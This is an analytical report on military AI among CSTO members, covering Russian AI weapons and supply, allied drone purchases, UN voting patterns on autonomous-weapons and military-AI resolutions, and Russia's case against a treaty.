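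The plans for 2026 tied the allies' exercises more closely to the Russian army's. Interaction, Search and Echelon were to take place at training grounds in Russia's Central Military District, with scenarios linked to Tsentr-2026, a large Russian exercise. The Military Committee also wanted companies from member states to keep demonstrating new and experimental weapons at joint exercises. Russian AI products could obviously reach allied armies through such demonstrations. Manufacturers would choose what to demonstrate based on what they want to sell, so there would be evidence of allied demand only if orders followed.

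### What Russia can supply

Russia made military AI a priority of its state arms programme for 2027–2033, and its defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022, according to Puranen and Kukkola (2025) in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*. They caution that debates among Russian military scholars do not fully match how the armed forces prepare for war, and that the fighting in Ukraine has turned attention back to winning large conventional wars. An ally could probably get ideas, training and some equipment from Russia, but adopting a concept does not mean that Russia has a finished system to export.

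In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using an onboard computer built around a chip from the American company Nvidia. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing Western parts in Russian weapons, but it also has access to the wreckage. If this description is right, Russia has at least one AI-enabled weapon but depends on foreign components to make it. Russia's own army would also get these drones before any ally while the war lasts.

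In November 2026, Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexei Overchuk, offered the allies broader technological cooperation. He told a security forum in Moscow that strengthening the alliance's "technological leadership" was a priority of Russia's chairmanship and called for research institutes, industry and government bodies to work together, according to RIA Novosti. The Russian business news agency Prime reported that the areas included digital technology, communications and information security. Overchuk said an exhibition at the forum was a chance to start specific projects, but neither agency named one. The offer is broad enough to include military AI, though it may lead only to products such as office software and secure telephones.

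### What the allies buy and build

The allies' drone purchases are easier to document than any use of AI, and several of the best-known suppliers are not Russian. Kazakhstan has bought Wing Loong drones from China and Anka drones from Turkey. In 2022, it also agreed with Turkish Aerospace Industries, which makes the Anka, to produce the drone in Kazakhstan. A crew on the ground decides what these aircraft attack, so they are not autonomous weapons. Kazakhstan also has an AI law and supercomputers, but these are not evidence that its army uses AI.

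Kyrgyzstan acquired Bayraktar TB2 armed drones from the Turkish company Baykar in 2021. Human crews choose the drones' targets. Kyrgyzstan used them in September 2022 during border fighting with Tajikistan, another member of the alliance. The two countries settled their border in 2025, but the fighting gives each a reason to be careful about sharing targeting data or drone software with the other.

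In May 2022, Tajikistan and Iran opened a factory in Dushanbe to produce the Ababil-2, an Iranian drone. The factory shows that Tajikistan wanted to make drones at home, but a production line for an older Iranian design is weak evidence of AI. Rahmon's proposal to use AI against terrorism is more directly relevant, but it was a suggestion to the alliance and did not describe anything Tajikistan already had.

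These purchases conflict with the Parliamentary Assembly's recommendation that members prefer technology developed within the alliance. Turkey belongs to NATO, and its drones use their own control stations, data links and software. A common CSTO system for drones would have to work with this equipment or replace it. Replacing it would be expensive, and connecting it to a Russian network would probably require help from the Turkish manufacturers, who could refuse, as could their government.

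Armenia's 2021 plan for AI in its armed forces does not prove that it has a working system. Since its break with the alliance, Armenia has bought major weapons from India and France, including artillery, air defence missiles and radars. If its army adopts AI, there is little reason to expect Russia to supply it.

Belarus is Russia's most natural partner because their armies and arms industries already work closely together. It designs its own drones, but a well-documented Belarusian weapon that uses AI is harder to find. Lukashenko has warned about self-learning combat systems, but his warnings don't show that Belarus has any.

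## How the members vote and speak at the United Nations

If the CSTO's members had a common policy on military AI, it ought to be visible in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. All 193 UN members sit on it. They vote on resolutions there, usually around the start of November, and again in a plenary meeting of the Assembly, usually in December. The totals differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the two votes. The resolutions do not bind any army, so a government risks fairly little by voting against an ally.

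### Six resolutions on military AI

Three series of UN resolutions address military AI. Austria has put forward a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea have led a second series since 2024 on AI in the military domain, which covers uses from logistics to targeting. Mexico introduced a third in 2025 on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, meaning the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to launch.

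| Resolution | Stage | Armenia | Belarus | Kazakhstan | Kyrgyzstan | Russia | Tajikistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Plenary | Yes or did not vote | No | Yes or did not vote | Yes or did not vote | No | Yes or did not vote |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Plenary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military AI, 2024 | Plenary | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against | No | Not against |
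| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | First Committee | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Did not vote |
| Military AI, 2025 | First Committee | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear command and control, 2025 | First Committee | Did not vote | Abstained | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The 2024 vote on autonomous weapons comes from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). For 2023, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) names only the states that opposed the resolution or abstained, so the other four members either voted yes or were absent. Only Russia and North Korea opposed the 2024 resolution on military AI, so "not against" in that row could mean a yes, an abstention or an absence. The table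 ends with the 2025 session.

Russia voted no all six times. Belarus also voted no on autonomous weapons every year but on nothing else, and no other ally voted no.

The plenary votes of 1 December 2025 followed the same pattern. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Russia opposed all three AI resolutions. Belarus opposed the one on autonomous weapons and abstained on the one on military AI. Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan opposed none of them.

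### How often the allies vote with Russia

Four of the six votes have a complete roll call. Belarus voted the same way as Russia in two of those four, and Tajikistan in none.

| Ally | Same vote as Russia | Yes | Abstained | Did not vote | Share matching Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Belarus | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
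| Tajikistan | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Including the two votes with incomplete roll calls would give Belarus three matches in six and leave the others at zero. Counting an abstention as half a match, as some researchers do, would raise Belarus to 75% on the four complete votes and leave the others unchanged, since no other ally abstained.

Four votes is a small sample, but votes on individual paragraphs, which any state can request before the vote on a whole text, provide more evidence. The First Committee held fourteen of these on the 2025 military AI resolution. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan voted yes every time. Belarus abstained every time, while Russia abstained on six paragraphs and voted no on eight. Belarus was closer to Russia on autonomous weapons. The committee voted separately on three of the paragraphs that set out what the Assembly decides or requests, and Belarus voted as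 Russia did on all three.

Kyrgyzstan took part in none of the fourteen paragraph votes on military AI and then voted for the whole resolution. It did the same with the nuclear text. It might have lacked instructions on the details, or preferred not to oppose Russia on individual paragraphs. Its delegate's absence is a less likely explanation for the nuclear text, because Kyrgyzstan voted on individual paragraphs of a nuclear test ban resolution at the same meeting.

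Armenia's break with the CSTO does not explain why it votes differently from Russia on AI. Armenia had not opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons even before it froze its participation in the alliance. Its votes also look much like those of Kazakhstan, which still takes part fully. However, Armenia is the only CSTO member that the United Nations lists as a co-sponsor of the 2025 military AI resolution.

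Armenia did not vote on the nuclear resolution. Its delegation voted on other nuclear texts at that meeting, so this was probably deliberate. It also abstained that day on two broad nuclear disarmament resolutions that all three Central Asian members supported, so caution about nuclear questions in general seems a more likely reason than any particular view of AI.

### Russia's case against a treaty

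Before the first vote on autonomous weapons in November 2023, Russia's delegate said Russia would vote against the whole draft and four of its paragraphs but abstain on others, according to the official United Nations record of the meeting. Russia has made three main arguments in its statements and submissions on autonomous weapons.

Russia argues that a treaty is unnecessary and would come too early. States have not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, and a ban without a definition might cover useful military systems or hold back civil research. Russia also argues that autonomy can make an attack more accurate, because a machine does not panic or get tired. That is possible for some weapons in some settings, such as defending a ship against missiles. It is much less clear for a drone searching for people in a town, where the hard part is judging who is a fighter.

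Russia's legal argument is that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. These rules already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Russia also holds that the people who order and operate the weapons remain responsible for them. It accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to decide how. An army could, for example, limit an attack's area, duration and types of target, or keep a way to call it off.

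Supporters of a treaty mostly agree that existing law applies, but they doubt that it is enough. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will strike, or when, can hardly weigh the harm to civilians in advance, and if it strikes the wrong people, it may be hard to prove in court that anyone intended it. More than 100 countries see a need for a new treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions, according to Human Rights Watch. They think the law's general duties need specific rules, like those that earlier treaties added on landmines and blinding lasers.

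The remaining argument is about where to hold the talks. Russia wants the subject to stay in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, where diplomats sit with military and technical specialists and the main military powers take part. It objects to parallel discussions in the General Assembly. Its position has some merit, since a treaty without the countries that build the weapons would restrain few of them. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so Russia can block a result there, whereas it has lost every vote in the Assembly by a wide margin.

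Masadykov complained of a "legal vacuum", but Russia says humanitarian law already fills it. The two positions are compatible only if Masadykov was giving a general warning about an arms race and not asking for new law. That may well be the case, since neither he nor his predecessor is reported to have proposed a treaty, so Russia has had no proposal to reject. In 2024 the CSTO parliamentarians recommended that humans be able to intervene and stop a system, which is also close to what Russia already accepts.

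### Belarus, Kazakhstan and the others

Belarus's votes suggest that it shares Russia's objection to rules on autonomous weapons but sees less reason to oppose a general discussion of military AI. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the 2025 resolution on military AI set up a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 for states to exchange views, followed by a factual summary for the First Committee. Russia voted against the paragraph that created these exchanges. Belarus abstained, and Armenia, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan voted in favour.

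Belarus has explained its position much less fully than Russia, so it is hard to tell whether its no vote on autonomous weapons reflects conviction or loyalty to Russia. Its abstentions are more informative, because a government that simply copied Russia would have voted no on all three texts in 2025.

Kazakhstan is the ally whose disagreement with Russia is easiest to explain. Mexico presented the nuclear resolution on behalf of five states, including Kazakhstan. The Assembly demanded in it that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan for forty years, and Kazakhstan gave up the arsenal it inherited. Opposition to nuclear weapons has been part of its foreign policy ever since.

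The same history affects votes unrelated to AI. In the same session, Kazakhstan and Kiribati led a resolution on a 2026 meeting about assisting victims and cleaning up the environment. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan co-sponsored it, and Armenia and Belarus voted for it. Russia voted against it, as did France, Britain and North Korea. The three Central Asian members also belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a treaty they signed in 2006, which probably explains their shared vote in favor of the resolution on nuclear command and control better than their CSTO membership does.

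Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have a shorter record on weapons. Both voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and the 2025 resolution on military AI. Tajikistan then missed the First Committee's 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, although it voted on military AI the same day, and one missed vote is not enough to show a change of policy.

Voting for Austria's resolution also commits a government to less than campaigners might hope. In the 2025 text, the Assembly called on the parties to the CCW to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A state can support that and still oppose a ban later, or accept only rules too weak to change what its army buys.

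### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Its current task is to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding in advance whether the result will be a treaty. The group had to finish before the convention's review conference in November 2026, where the parties were to consider its work.

In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). AFP called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. Because the expert group works by consensus, Russia would normally have had to at least let the text pass. That would be a concession, because Russia has used the lack of a definition as an argument against a treaty.

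Russia could agree to the definition without accepting a treaty or any limits on the weapons. A definition only settles which weapons the parties are discussing. They would still have to decide whether to ban some of them, how much human control to require for the rest, and whether any of these rules should be binding.

### Declarations outside the UN

Outside the United Nations, the United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It asks states to review new weapons for legality, train their operators and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Of the six CSTO members, only Armenia endorsed it.

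The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Dutch did not invite Russia to the first summit, and Russia has not endorsed the summits' outcomes. The Netherlands and South Korea also lead the UN resolution on military AI. Russia probably sees that resolution as an attempt to bring into the UN a process it had no part in designing. That would help explain why Russia opposes even a three-day exchange of views, though this view doesn't seem to have persuaded its allies.

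### Civil AI

The members look much more united on civil AI, but largely because the Assembly has adopted the main resolutions without a vote. Without a roll call, the record does not distinguish governments that like a text from those that mildly dislike it or have not examined it. Counting such resolutions as agreement would make almost any two countries look like close allies, including Russia and the United States.

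The General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one on helping developing countries build AI capacity that July, both without a vote. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, as do the two bodies the Assembly created in August 2025, an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. This limit suits the CSTO's parliamentarians, who had asked for UN rules on civil AI only.

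Tajikistan has been the most active of the smaller members. In July 2025, the Assembly adopted Tajikistan's resolution on the role of AI in the sustainable development of Central Asia, again without a vote. This was a national and regional initiative that did not go through the alliance.

### What the votes can show about coordination

Voting alike is weak evidence of coordination. The United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, then switched and opposed all three AI resolutions in 2025. By the measure used above, it matched Russia on all three votes in the First Committee that year, while Belarus matched Russia on one. Yet the United States is not part of Russia's bloc. The two countries voted alike because both wanted to keep their freedom of action.

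Countries that fear Russia have hesitated too. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in a 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Governments on either side may be reluctant to endorse limits on weapons they expect to need.

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan all voted yes on the 2025 resolution on military AI, but this proves little because nearly every country did. The resolution passed the First Committee by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The nuclear resolution is a better test because the vote was more divided, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the three again voted together and against Russia.

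All six members sponsored the 2025 resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. Sponsoring a resolution takes more effort than voting for it, and this shows that the members can act together when their interests agree. They have done nothing comparable on military AI, and the CSTO does not appear to have made a joint statement on AI at the UN. Russia and Kazakhstan would find it difficult to agree on a statement about autonomous weapons unless it avoided the question of new rules.

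The votes rule out the strong claim that the allies follow Russia on military AI, but they can't show whether Russia ever asked them to. More than 150 countries voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, so four more no votes would not have changed the result, and Moscow may have decided that the matter was not worth pressuring its allies over.
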